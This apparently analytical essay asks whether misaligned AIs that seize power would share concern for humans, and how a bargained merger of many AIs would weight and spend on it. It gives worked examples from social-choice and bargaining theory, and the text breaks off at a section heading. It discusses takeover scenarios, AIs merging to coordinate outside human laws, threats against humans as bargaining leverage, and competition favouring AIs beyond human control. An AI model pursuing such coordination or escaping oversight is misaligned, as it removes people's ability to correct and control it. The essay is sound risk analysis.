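# Whether AI systems would share a preference for human welfare, and what a merger of many AIs would do with it

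## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what people intended for it. Several companies are building advanced AI at once, so if misaligned systems ever came to hold most of the world's power, there might be many of them, with different goals. They would have to deal with one another as well as with people. One way to do so is a merger, in which several AIs agree to act on a single compromise between their goals, or to build a successor that does. How humans fare afterwards depends on whether the compromise includes any goals that concern them, and on how much weight those goals get.

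If ten equally powerful AIs merge, and one cares slightly about humans while the other nine care about unrelated things, the merged AI will care about humans only about a tenth as much as that one did, because each AI's goals get equal weight in the compromise. If all ten care slightly about humans, to the same degree, the merged AI will care about humans as much as each of them did before, because their shares of the compromise add up on this point.

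An AI's human-regarding term is the part of its goals that values what happens to humans for its own sake. Its own aims are everything else it values, all of which compete for the same resources. A preference for human welfare is idiosyncratic when one AI in ten has a human-regarding term and the rest lack it or have it only by independent chance. The preference is correlated when the AIs tend to have or lack the term together because of a common cause, such as shared training data. A common cause can just as well leave all ten without it.

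A reader can estimate, at least roughly, which case is closer to the truth for the AIs that companies build now. The arithmetic comes first. It covers how much weight the human-regarding term keeps in a merger, what a merged AI would spend on humans at that weight, and how the odds change when ten AIs share one chance of caring instead of having ten separate chances. The evidence on current models follows. It covers how alike their preferences are, which stage of training makes them alike, and whether the preferences they share include concern for humans at all.

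### Utility functions and the weighted sum

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Under expected utility theory, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an agent who is unsure what will happen should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

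The utility numbers come from choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains this with fruit. If someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, bananas get 1 and coconuts get 0. To find the utility of a strawberry, we offer this person a gamble that gives either a banana or a coconut. The utility is the chance of a banana that makes the gamble exactly as good to them as a strawberry for certain. If an even chance is just good enough, strawberries score 0.5. If a slim chance is enough, they score close to 0. Choosing other fruits as endpoints stretches or shifts the scale without changing any of this person's decisions, but the choice becomes a problem when two agents' numbers have to be added together.

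An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for some party and worse for none. Parties to a merger have reason to want this, because under any other arrangement at least one of them could do better without making another worse off. The corresponding requirement for the compromise goal is the Pareto condition. If every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, the compromise goal must rank the first at least as high, and strictly higher if some party strictly prefers it.

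The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the parties and the compromise all follow expected utility theory, and the compromise satisfies the Pareto condition, then the compromise maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses a coin toss, and it also applies to two AIs. Under one plan, heads gives both AIs what they want and tails gives neither anything. Under another, heads satisfies only AI A and tails only AI B. Each AI has an even chance of getting what it wants under either plan, so it is indifferent between them, and by the Pareto condition the compromise must be indifferent too. If we set the value of the outcome where neither gets anything at zero, the compromise can be indifferent only if satisfying both AIs is worth exactly as much to it as satisfying A alone plus satisfying B alone.

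Harsanyi wanted a foundation for utilitarian ethics, so he was describing a moral judgement where a merger would have a compromise. The usual objection to his argument is that utilities derived from preferences over gambles need not measure anyone's well-being. This hardly matters for a merger, because the parties bargain over what they prefer, whether or not it is good for them. Critics also reject the premises, especially the axioms of expected utility theory, and that objection applies to mergers too. Small violations of the Pareto condition change the result little. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proved that if a group's utility function violates the condition by no more than a fixed margin, it stays within half that margin of some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

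Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, so AIs with no judge above them would have to settle the weights by bargaining. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the essayist Brian Tomasik argues that parties with more power get more of what they want in such bargains, whatever our intuitions about fairness. A party's power weight is the share of the compromise it can command in bargaining, and the power weights sum to one. The merged weight is the weight of the human-regarding term in the compromise goal.

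### Why AIs might merge

The cryptographer Wei Dai made the case for merging in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which starts from two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which removes some of these costs but adds the cost of continually monitoring the people who run the joint company, who still have interests of their own. AIs would face the same choice, but with different obstacles. Two of them could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and assets. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs, and concluded that a whole society of AIs might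 voluntarily merge into one.

Minds that cannot merge in this way could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. Dai noted that the process might then stop at two blocs, because no third party would remain to verify the last changes.

LessWrong's idea of *values handshakes* is based on an example by the essayist Scott Alexander, in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. A war would waste resources and might ruin the winner, so they build a successor that pursues the two goals in a 60-40 mix. Merging also works better than a treaty that splits the universe in half, because the successor can use each resource for the product it suits best.

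Even if both AIs know the odds, they still need a way to enforce a deal. Suppose they agree to settle by a lottery with the same 60-40 chances, but nothing binds them to the result. If the stronger AI loses the draw, it can attack anyway with a 60% chance of winning, so the weaker one's chance of prevailing falls from 40% to 16%. Among humans, this lack of enforcement may block agreements more than any difficulty in finding a fair split. Dai argues that merging attracts AIs because once the successor holds all the assets, nobody is left who could break the deal.

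*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, describes a deal that is harder to carry out than the one in Dai's sketch. Three AIs divide space among themselves and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. They need nearly a year to get enough chips made that can run only Consensus-1, and even then they are only fairly certain that it has the goals they meant to give it. The scenario isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but it illustrates a difficulty missing from Dai's sketch, which is that AIs that build a successor have their own alignment problem. Humans get a quarter of space because one of the three AIs represents them, while the other two care little for Earth. This is the idiosyncratic case, but humans do better in it because the one AI that cares about them has a large power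 weight.

Dai soon found cases in which AIs would refuse a simple weighted sum of their goals. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined an AI that counts only a universe at least 60% converted into paperclips as a success, and another that demands the same for staples. A successor with the summed goal would pursue whichever target looked slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the worse odds can foresee this and would reject the merger. It would accept a roughly even chance of getting its own target, but an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss between two goals to the better of the two. The AIs could toss the coin before building the successor, provided the loser cannot back out, and the successor would then have only the winner's goals. Concern for humans would survive if both AIs had it, but if only one did, it would survive only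 if that AI won.

Differing beliefs can also block a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise bring 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so each alone would expect 2.7 units from trying and would go ahead. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying one, and leave the safe shut, so both AIs would reject the merger. The plain weighted sum therefore works best for parties that have similar beliefs and that value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that dividing the resources suits everyone.

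Merging matters to people because it would remove a protection they might otherwise count on. The economist Robin Hanson has compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to retirees in a foreign country, who live well as long as the locals respect their property. If the machines relied on the same laws to keep peace among themselves, they would have a reason to uphold those laws for everyone. Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. Human welfare would then depend on the merged AI's compromise goal. Dai added that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it probably could not merge with one that does not, and would lose the advantages of coordination. If so, competition would favour AIs outside human control.

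### The objection from neural networks

Today's AIs are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve. Nobody writes a utility function into these networks or can read one out of them. Critics of the merger argument therefore say that talk of AIs averaging their utility functions is no better founded than talk of humans doing so, and that an AI inspecting another's code would be like a person trying to build trust from a brain scan. Trust is harder still because software can be copied and run anywhere, which makes it hard to punish an AI for breaking an agreement.

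Dai has given two answers. One is that AIs which keep improving themselves would probably end up with a stable, explicit representation of their values, because it protects them against drift and manipulation and makes deals easier. The other is that AIs can negotiate over what a successor should value and then build it together, which doesn't require a utility function at any point. The nearest human counterpart is having and raising children together, but Dai expects AIs to create successors much more reliably and with far fewer resources.

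The second answer is better because it requires only that the AIs can describe what they want and can train a successor to want it. It is also less exact than Harsanyi's theorem. Nascimento's result does not fix this, since it loosens the Pareto condition but still assumes parties with well-defined utilities. For AIs without them, the weighted sum is an approximation to whatever they would negotiate. Dai also noted that an AI with simple values, such as one that wants only paperclips, has an advantage because its goal is easier to state and to verify. Concern for human welfare is hard to specify, and some of it could be lost when the AIs write down the successor's goals, even if every party had it.

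### Where a model's preferences could come from

If nobody writes an AI's preferences in, training must produce them, and whether two AIs share a preference depends on how much of their training they share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict mostly human-written text from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but does not yet behave as an assistant. The training text comes from across the internet, so companies that never exchange data may still train on much of the same material.

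Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward the outputs that human raters prefer, and reward correct results on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. A company can deliberately shape its model at this stage, so two models with near-identical pretraining could diverge. They could also become more alike if companies reward the same conduct.

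Distillation links models more directly. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. A student might pick up its teacher's preferences along with its skills. Many developers publish little about their data and methods, so outsiders can seldom trace such links directly, and much of the evidence has to come from comparing how finished models behave.

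### Caring about humans and sparing them

An AI could leave humans alive without caring about them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes an AI that cares at least a little about people from one that keeps them alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. The reward might come from an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or from a distant party that the AI can never contact but expects to return the favour, an arrangement known as acausal trade. An AI might also spare people because they are useful, for example to keep its human allies during a takeover.

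The human-regarding term includes only care for humans for their own sake, because only that care is part of what the AI values and so enters the compromise as a goal. An AI that spares its allies because they are useful has no reason to continue once they stop being useful, and it would not use bargaining power to have their welfare written into a successor. Payment is also separate from care, since an outsider who wants humans alive can make the same offer to a merged AI as to any of its parents, and the amount needed does not depend on how many of the parents cared. Greenblatt guesses there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, but that figure covers both care and payment. The probability of care alone must be lower, and how much lower is in dispute.

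## Calculating the weight that humans get in a merger

Suppose that some of the AIs entering a merger care about humans for their own sake, though only a little. Simple algebra then gives the amount of concern that the merged AI keeps. We can write the utility of AI number i as

Uᵢ = (1 − εᵢ)Vᵢ + εᵢH

where Vᵢ is the value of an outcome for the AI's own aims, H is its value for humans, and εᵢ (epsilon, a common symbol for a small number) is the weight of the human-regarding term. Both V and H run from 0, for the worst outcome the AIs could bring about, to 1, for the best. An AI with an ε of 0.001 would sacrifice about a thousandth of the full range of its own aims to take humans from the worst outcome to the best, and no more than that. H has no number attached because the formula assumes that every AI that cares about humans wants the same things for them.

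The merger multiplies each AI's utility by its power weight wᵢ and adds the results. If we collect the terms, the compromise goal is

Σ wᵢ(1 − εᵢ)Vᵢ + (Σ wᵢεᵢ)H

where Σ means a sum over all the AIs. The merged weight is therefore Σ wᵢεᵢ. Because the power weights sum to one, this is an average of the AIs' separate weights for humans, in which a stronger AI counts for more.

The formula also covers AIs that build no successor but act separately to serve the compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studied such bargains between agents too far apart ever to meet. If the agents' contributions add up, and each agent can make small trade-offs between goals, they reach a Pareto optimal outcome only when they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. Suppose one agent could produce two more units of utility for B by giving up one unit for A, while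 another could produce one more unit for A by giving up one for B. If both made the switch, B would gain a unit and A would lose nothing, so their original choices were not Pareto optimal.

### Ten AIs with equal and unequal power

In a merger of ten AIs with equal power, each has a power weight of 0.1. If one of them cares about humans, with an ε of 0.001, the merged weight is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. If three care that much, it is 0.0003, and if all ten do, it is 0.001.

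If one AI has a power weight of 0.4 and the other nine share the remaining 0.6 equally, each of the nine has about 0.067. If only the strong AI cares about humans, their merged weight is 0.0004. If only one of the weak AIs cares, it is about 0.00007, a sixth as much. But if all ten care equally, the merged weight is 0.001, however they divide the power.

The AIs might also care about humans to different degrees. If the strong AI has an ε of 0.001 and the nine weak ones have 0.0001, the merged weight is 0.00046, more than double the plain average of 0.00019. If we swap the two values, the merged weight is 0.00064, well below the plain average of 0.00091. The merged weight therefore depends partly on whether what makes an AI powerful also makes it care more or less about humans.

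The concern of ten AIs "adds up" only in the sense that their ten contributions of 0.0001 sum to 0.001, after the merger has cut each AI's contribution to a tenth. The merged ε is an average, so it can't exceed the largest ε that goes into it. If every AI has an ε of 0.001, no merger among them will produce an AI with an ε of 0.002, however many there are. Sharing the preference prevents its weight from being diluted but doesn't increase it. If a single AI with an ε of 0.001 would care too little to do anything for humans, and the merged AI pursued one undivided alternative goal, humans would be no better off for the merger.

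### Human welfare against the AIs' own aims

A merged AI would usually have many goals, however, and human welfare gains weight relative to each of the others because all the AIs share it. In a single AI, human welfare has a weight of 0.001 and the AI's own aims have 0.999, so human welfare counts about a thousandth as much. When ten such AIs with unrelated aims merge, each AI's own aims keep only about a tenth of the total weight, because the other nine AIs give them none. Human welfare still has 0.001, because all ten give it that weight. It now counts about a hundredth as much as any one AI's own aims, ten times as much as before.

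Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* similarly contrasts goods that one agent values with goods that all agents value. How much humans gain from the better ratio depends on how the merged AI turns weights into spending.

Human welfare gains weight in the merger only if the AIs' own aims differ. If common training gave all ten AIs the same aims of their own as well as the same concern for humans, they would all have the same utility function. The compromise would be that function, and human welfare would still count a thousandth as much as the AIs' own aims. The worst combination for humans is nine AIs with identical aims and no concern for humans, and a tenth with the same aims plus a little concern.

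| Which AIs care about humans | The AIs' own aims | Merged weight | Human welfare relative to its largest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten | All different | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| One of ten | All the same | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| All ten | All different | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| All ten | All the same | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The aims of real AIs would probably fall somewhere between identical and unrelated. Suppose each of ten AIs divides the weight it gives its own aims evenly between one that all ten share, such as completing tasks, and one that it alone holds. After the merger, human welfare counts about a fiftieth as much as each private aim, but only a five-hundredth as much as the common one, which keeps almost half of the total weight because all ten AIs share it.

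A rule of thumb covers all these cases, provided the AIs that hold an aim hold it to the same degree. A merger multiplies the weight of human welfare relative to a rival aim by the total power weight of the AIs that care about humans, divided by the total power weight of the AIs that hold the rival aim. If all ten AIs care about humans and one holds the rival aim, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1, a tenfold gain. If all ten hold both aims, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes. If one cares about humans and all ten hold the rival aim, human welfare falls to a tenth of the relative weight it had in the AI that cared.

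The weight that human welfare gains in a merger depends on how widely AIs share concern for humans compared with their other aims. If training makes models alike in everything, merging them doesn't raise the weight of human welfare relative to those other aims, so a close resemblance among today's models isn't good news in itself. The gain is large only if AIs agree about human welfare while differing a good deal in their other aims.

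### Putting utilities on one scale

All these sums assume that one unit of utility means the same thing for every AI. The AIs' preferences don't guarantee this, since multiplying one AI's utilities by ten leaves its choices unchanged but gives that AI ten times the weight in the sum. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) discuss the same difficulty for people and for moral theories in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

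The simplest remedy is the zero-one rule used above, which scores every party's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer to equalise the variance of each party's utilities, which measures how widely they spread around their average across all the options. They argue that this comes closest to giving every party an equal say.

The choice of rule can matter a good deal when only one AI cares about humans. Suppose two equally powerful AIs face a hundred possible outcomes. AI A's own aims succeed in just one of them, and AI B's succeed in fifty. The zero-one rule treats the two alike. The variance rule stretches A's utilities about five times as much as B's, because A's are nearly all the same and so have a small variance. If only A cares about humans, with an ε of 0.001, the merged weight is 0.0005 under the zero-one rule and about 0.0008 under the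 variance rule. If only B cares, the variance rule gives about 0.0002. If both care equally, the weight is 0.001 under either rule, for the same reason that the division of power made no difference.

Even if the AIs share a preference for human welfare, the size of each AI's ε still depends on which outcomes for humans we take as worst and best. Suppose an AI has an ε of 0.001 when the bottom of the scale is extinction. If we move the bottom to something much worse, which doubles the length of the scale, the same AI with the same preferences has an ε of about 0.002. Anyone who proposes a number for ε therefore has to say what range it covers and use the same range for every AI.

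Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares several scaling rules and finds no clear winner. Under the zero-one rule, the results stay the same when someone adds a duplicate of an existing option, while under the variance rule they can change. Armstrong did not expect this advantage from such a crude method. But the zero-one rule also makes a party's influence depend on how bad its worst outcome is, and Armstrong worries that this invites extortion. Under all of the rules, a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter proposed scaling utilities so that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, then found a flaw. A party with diminishing returns values the next dollar more when it has less money, so the rule lowers its weight, which leaves it with still less money, and so on until it has nothing.

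Treutlein's more basic objection is that a scaling rule may produce a deal that one party would refuse. In one example, two players have utilities with equal variance, and both get 0 if they make no deal. The plan with the highest total gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second player has no reason to join. Because there is no judge to impose a scaling rule on the AIs, it makes more sense to ask what weights they would reach by bargaining.

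### Bargaining in place of fixed weights

The standard answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution. Each party's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility if talks fail, and the solution is the deal that makes the product of these gains as large as possible. Measuring one party's utility in different units multiplies every possible product by the same number, so it doesn't change which deal is best, and we don't need to compare utilities between parties. An asymmetric version raises each party's gain to a power that reflects its bargaining strength. The solution also has some support from models of how bargaining proceeds. Treutlein describes one in which the parties take turns making offers and the talks may collapse after any refusal. As the chance of collapse approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution.

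Nash bargaining still produces a weighted sum, as any Pareto optimal deal does, but the weights now depend on the deal. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains, each multiplied by that party's bargaining strength. A small increase in one party's utility raises the logarithm of its gain by about that increase divided by the gain. Near the solution, each AI's weight is therefore proportional to its bargaining strength divided by its gain, so the more an AI gains from the merger, the less weight each further unit of its utility gets.

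If ten equally strong AIs gain equally from the merger, their weights are 0.1 each and the earlier results stand. Suppose instead that the one AI that cares about humans gains twice as much as each of the others, perhaps because it would have done badly in a war. Its weight falls to about 0.053, and the merged weight falls from 0.0001 to about 0.00005. If all ten care about humans equally, the merged weight is 0.001 regardless of how much each gains.

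Parties can also threaten to make things worse for others if there is no deal. Treutlein shows that if they choose their fallback positions this way, the Nash solution can be worse than everyone simply pursuing their own goals. When only one of the ten AIs cares about humans, the other nine could threaten humans to win concessions from it. At an ε of 0.001 they would win little, because the AI would give up only about a thousandth of its own range to save humans from the worst outcome. If all ten care, an AI that carried out the threat would also damage something it values.

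The Nash solution may also be unstable. Treutlein gives conditions under which some parties could do better by leaving and making a separate deal. If the only AI that cares about humans stays out of the merger, the merged weight is zero, but if every AI cares to the same degree, any group that merges will have a merged weight of 0.001.

### Copies of one model

Counting the parties is complicated because a company can run many copies of one model. Treutlein considers three players who must divide a surplus between two goals, one shared by two of the players and the other held by the third. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of all three players' gains, so the pair's gain is counted twice. If x is the share that goes to the pair's goal, the product is x × x × (1 − x), which is largest when x is two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives all players the same fraction of the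 best result they could hope for. Here that means half for each goal, as if the pair were one player.

Under Nash bargaining, copies work like extra power. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved this in general for bargains between two sides. Unequal bargaining strength can produce exactly the same results as equal strength with several identical players on one or both sides. For example, a side with twice the other's strength is equivalent to two identical players against one.

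This holds only while the copies bargain separately. In *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, Chae and Heidhues found that players in a pure bargaining problem do worse if they form a coalition and negotiate as a single party. Outsiders gain because the coalition counts as one party instead of several. In Treutlein's example, the share of the surplus going to the pair's goal would fall from two thirds to half. Chae and Heidhues also describe other kinds of bargaining in which forming a coalition benefits its members.

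Suppose that seven of the ten AIs are copies of one model and the other three are different models. If every copy counts separately, the copied model has a power weight of 0.7. If the copies count as one party, there are four parties and the copied model has a power weight of 0.25. When only the copied model cares about humans, the merged weight on human welfare is 0.0007 with the copies counted separately and 0.00025 with them counted together. When all the models care, it is 0.001 either way, but the counting method still affects the tenfold gain because copies share their own aims as well as their concern for humans. With the copies counted separately, those aims get a weight of about 0.7, and human welfare counts only about 0.0014 times as much as they do. With the copies counted as one party, human welfare counts 0.004 times as much as those aims.

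The AIs seem unlikely to agree to a simple headcount, since any of them could gain influence by copying itself the day before negotiations. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a better guide, citing the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two well-informed states should prefer a settlement to a war, with terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. By that standard, copies add to a model's power weight only if they control additional chips, money or weapons, rather than dividing the chips it already had.

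### AIs that disagree about the facts

Fixed weights cause problems when the merging AIs have different beliefs. Dai's example of the locked safe showed that AIs may reject a successor that averages their beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the form that a Pareto optimal compromise must take instead when two parties jointly build a machine to act for them. The result extends to any number of parties.

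*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. Neither has seen the cake or cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

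A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of the owners' utilities will never carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever the colour. If her weight is higher, it gives her the whole cake, and if it is lower, it gives the whole cake to Bob. When her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but at least one owner still expects less than 27.

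Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto optimal machine must judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has since observed. Influence therefore shifts toward the parties that predicted the observations better. If the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

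We can apply this rule to the ten AIs. Suppose that only one cares about humans, and that the merged AI observes something to which this AI gave a probability of 90% and the other nine gave 10%. Once we rescale the weights to sum to one, this AI has a weight of 0.5, and the merged AI's weight on humans rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005. If this AI had given 10% and the others 90%, its weight would fall to about 0.012 and the weight on humans to about 0.00001. After a few more observations that favored the same side, that side would have nearly all the influence. The weight on humans would then depend on whether the one AI that cares about them is good at forecasting.

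If all ten AIs care about humans, the surprises leave the merged weight at 0.001, but they can still reduce human welfare's gain relative to the AIs' own aims. If one AI predicts best and ends up with half the power weight, its own aims get half of the total, and human welfare counts a five-hundredth as much as those aims, down from a hundredth at the start. The AIs could also agree that human welfare matters but disagree about what would improve it. The machine evaluates each AI's share of the human-regarding term using that AI's own beliefs, so those shares could favour different plans.

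The theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and continue to disagree. Critch and Russell note that such a deal works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled, when someone has lost. A successor that holds all the assets, as in Dai's proposal, would remove that difficulty. Persistent disagreement may also be less common among AIs that learned from the same data than among people. If the training that gives AIs a shared concern for humans also gives them the same beliefs, fixed weights are a good approximation for those AIs. Differences in belief would matter most for an AI that is the only one to care about humans because its training was unusual.

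## From weight to outcome: what the compromise would spend on humans

A merged AI that gives human welfare a weight of 0.001 might spend all of its resources on humans, a thousandth of them, a billionth, or none. The amount depends on how the value of helping humans grows as the AI spends more on it, and three simple kinds of preference cover most of the possibilities. With a linear preference, each further unit of resources adds as much value as the one before, as it would for an AI that wants as many flourishing people as possible. With a satiable preference, spending adds no more value beyond some point, for example once everyone now living is safe and well. With a fixed-share preference, the AI devotes a set fraction of its resources to humans, regardless of how much that helps them.

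### Linear preferences and moral public goods

Suppose an AI has linear preferences for both human welfare and its own aims, with weights of 0.001 and 0.999, and each goal reaches its full value only if it gets all the resources. Each unit of resources then produces 999 times as much value when the AI uses it for its own aims. Because the preferences are linear, that ratio never changes, so the AI uses all the resources for its own aims.

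If ten such AIs with unrelated aims merge, human welfare keeps its weight of 0.001 and each AI's own aims have a weight of about 0.1, so humans still get nothing. If a thousand merge, each AI's own aims have a weight of 0.000999, slightly less than human welfare, so the merged AI spends everything on humans. Every party slightly prefers this to having a thousandth of the resources spent on its own aims. If only one AI cares about humans, they get nothing however many AIs merge. The merger dilutes that AI's concern, but it would have spent nothing on humans without the merger either.

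Forethought analyzes the same effect among people. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty, and that each of them values equally no matter who pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman described the resulting problem in 1962, when he wrote that people distressed by poverty might each be willing to give only if everyone else did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later discussed it in *Moral public goods*.

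In Forethought's opening example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can use it to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good. If they act separately, they all spend their galaxies on simulations. If they agree to spend them on the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

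A more detailed example has ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what the person spends on basic needs, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The square root means that each extra dollar of basics adds less than the last. An extra dollar adds 1/(2√x), which is more than the 0.025 from simulations until the person has spent $400. A dollar for the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so anyone deciding alone buys $400 of basics and spends the rest on simulations.

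With coordination, each person who gives a dollar brings in ten billion dollars, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05. That is twice what a dollar spent on simulations adds, and more than a dollar spent on basics adds beyond the first $100, so people cut back on both.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly all | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
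| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The switch needs at least five billion people because each values simulations five billion times as much as the shared good. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible for people, and ratios of a few billion are somewhat plausible. It concludes that distributing power widely, combined with some way to coordinate, could greatly increase spending on widely shared goals.

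The same arithmetic is less favorable to humans in a merger of AIs, which might have only a few parties. Ten AIs with linear preferences would spend on humans only if each valued human welfare at least a tenth as much as its own aims. Running more copies of the ten would not lower this threshold. If all the AIs also shared a rival aim, such as completing tasks, and gave it more weight than human welfare, humans would get nothing however many AIs joined.

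An aim can win out over human welfare even if not every party shares it. In an example from Forethought, people value simulations of themselves at 1 per unit of resources, benefits to their nation at 0.01, and the good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. If a billion of the world's ten billion people belong to the nation, coordinating with compatriots is worth 10 million to each of them, while coordinating with everyone is worth only 1 million. AIs from one company could likewise share an aim that they value much more than human welfare, and it could win even if most of the other parties had no interest in it.

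### Diminishing returns

Linear preferences are an extreme case. Forethought also analyses preferences in which each extra unit adds less value than the last, both for private goods and for the shared one. Spending on the shared good is then lowest when many people act separately, higher when one person controls everything, and highest when many people coordinate. A single owner spends more on it than many people acting separately because one person's private wants are satisfied sooner. Coordination outweighs this effect under several common utility functions, including the square root.

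Suppose an AI's utility is 0.999 times the square root of the share of resources spent on its own aims, plus 0.001 times the square root of the share spent on humans. If it controlled everything, it would spend about a millionth of its resources on humans. If ten such AIs with unrelated aims merged, they would spend about a hundred-thousandth, ten times as much. If the ten had equal resources and acted separately, they would spend about a ten-millionth in total. A merger in which only one of the ten cared about humans would also spend about a ten-millionth. With this utility function, the amount depends on both how many of the AIs care about humans and whether they merge, but humans get something in every case.

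It also matters whether the AIs' own aims can be satisfied. Forethought gives the example of people who each want only one unit of private goods and value the shared good a little. One person who controlled everything would buy a single unit and spend the rest on the shared good. If power were distributed among many people who coordinated, they might first have to buy a unit for each of them, which would leave less for the shared good.

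*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that AIs' unintended motivations may well take few resources to satisfy, with some forms of reward-seeking as the leading candidate. Suppose ten AIs were each satisfied with 1% of all resources. If no party had any other use for the remaining 90%, a merger would spend it on humans even if human welfare had a merged weight of only 0.0001. But one AI with limitless aims could claim the remainder. Forethought also expects agents with limited wants to end up with few resources, because they are less willing to take risky bets with large payoffs and would trade much of what they have to agents who want more.

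### Fixed shares

People seldom respond to prices as linear preferences would require. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they thought, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. Forethought therefore considers people who spend a fixed fraction of their budget on shared goals whatever the price. A person might behave this way if two parts of their mind, one with private aims and one with shared ones, bargained over the budget and reached the Nash solution.

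An AI has a fixed-share preference if its utility is (1 − ε) times the logarithm of its spending on its own aims plus ε times the logarithm of its spending on humans. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever spending doubles, so the AI does best by spending a fraction ε of its budget on humans. The zero-one scale does not apply, since the logarithm has no lowest value, but ε still serves as a weight. In a merger, humans get a share of the budget equal to the merged weight. If only one of ten equal AIs has this preference, with an ε of 0.001, humans get 0.01% of the resources, and if all ten do, they get 0.1%.

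This is the only one of the three shapes for which weight and budget share are the same. Diluting the weight reduces spending in exact proportion, and if the AIs share the preference, spending stays the same. Coordination does not raise spending in Forethought's version either, because each person there cares about their own contribution, not the total. If AIs cared about the total instead, ten separate AIs would each spend much less because the others were also spending, and their combined spending would fall from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Merging would restore it to 0.1%.

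Even 0.01% of the resources a spacefaring civilisation could reach would be an enormous amount for humans. An AI with this kind of preference would leave humans rich even if their welfare had so little weight that an AI with linear preferences would give them nothing.

### Free riding when the AIs stay separate

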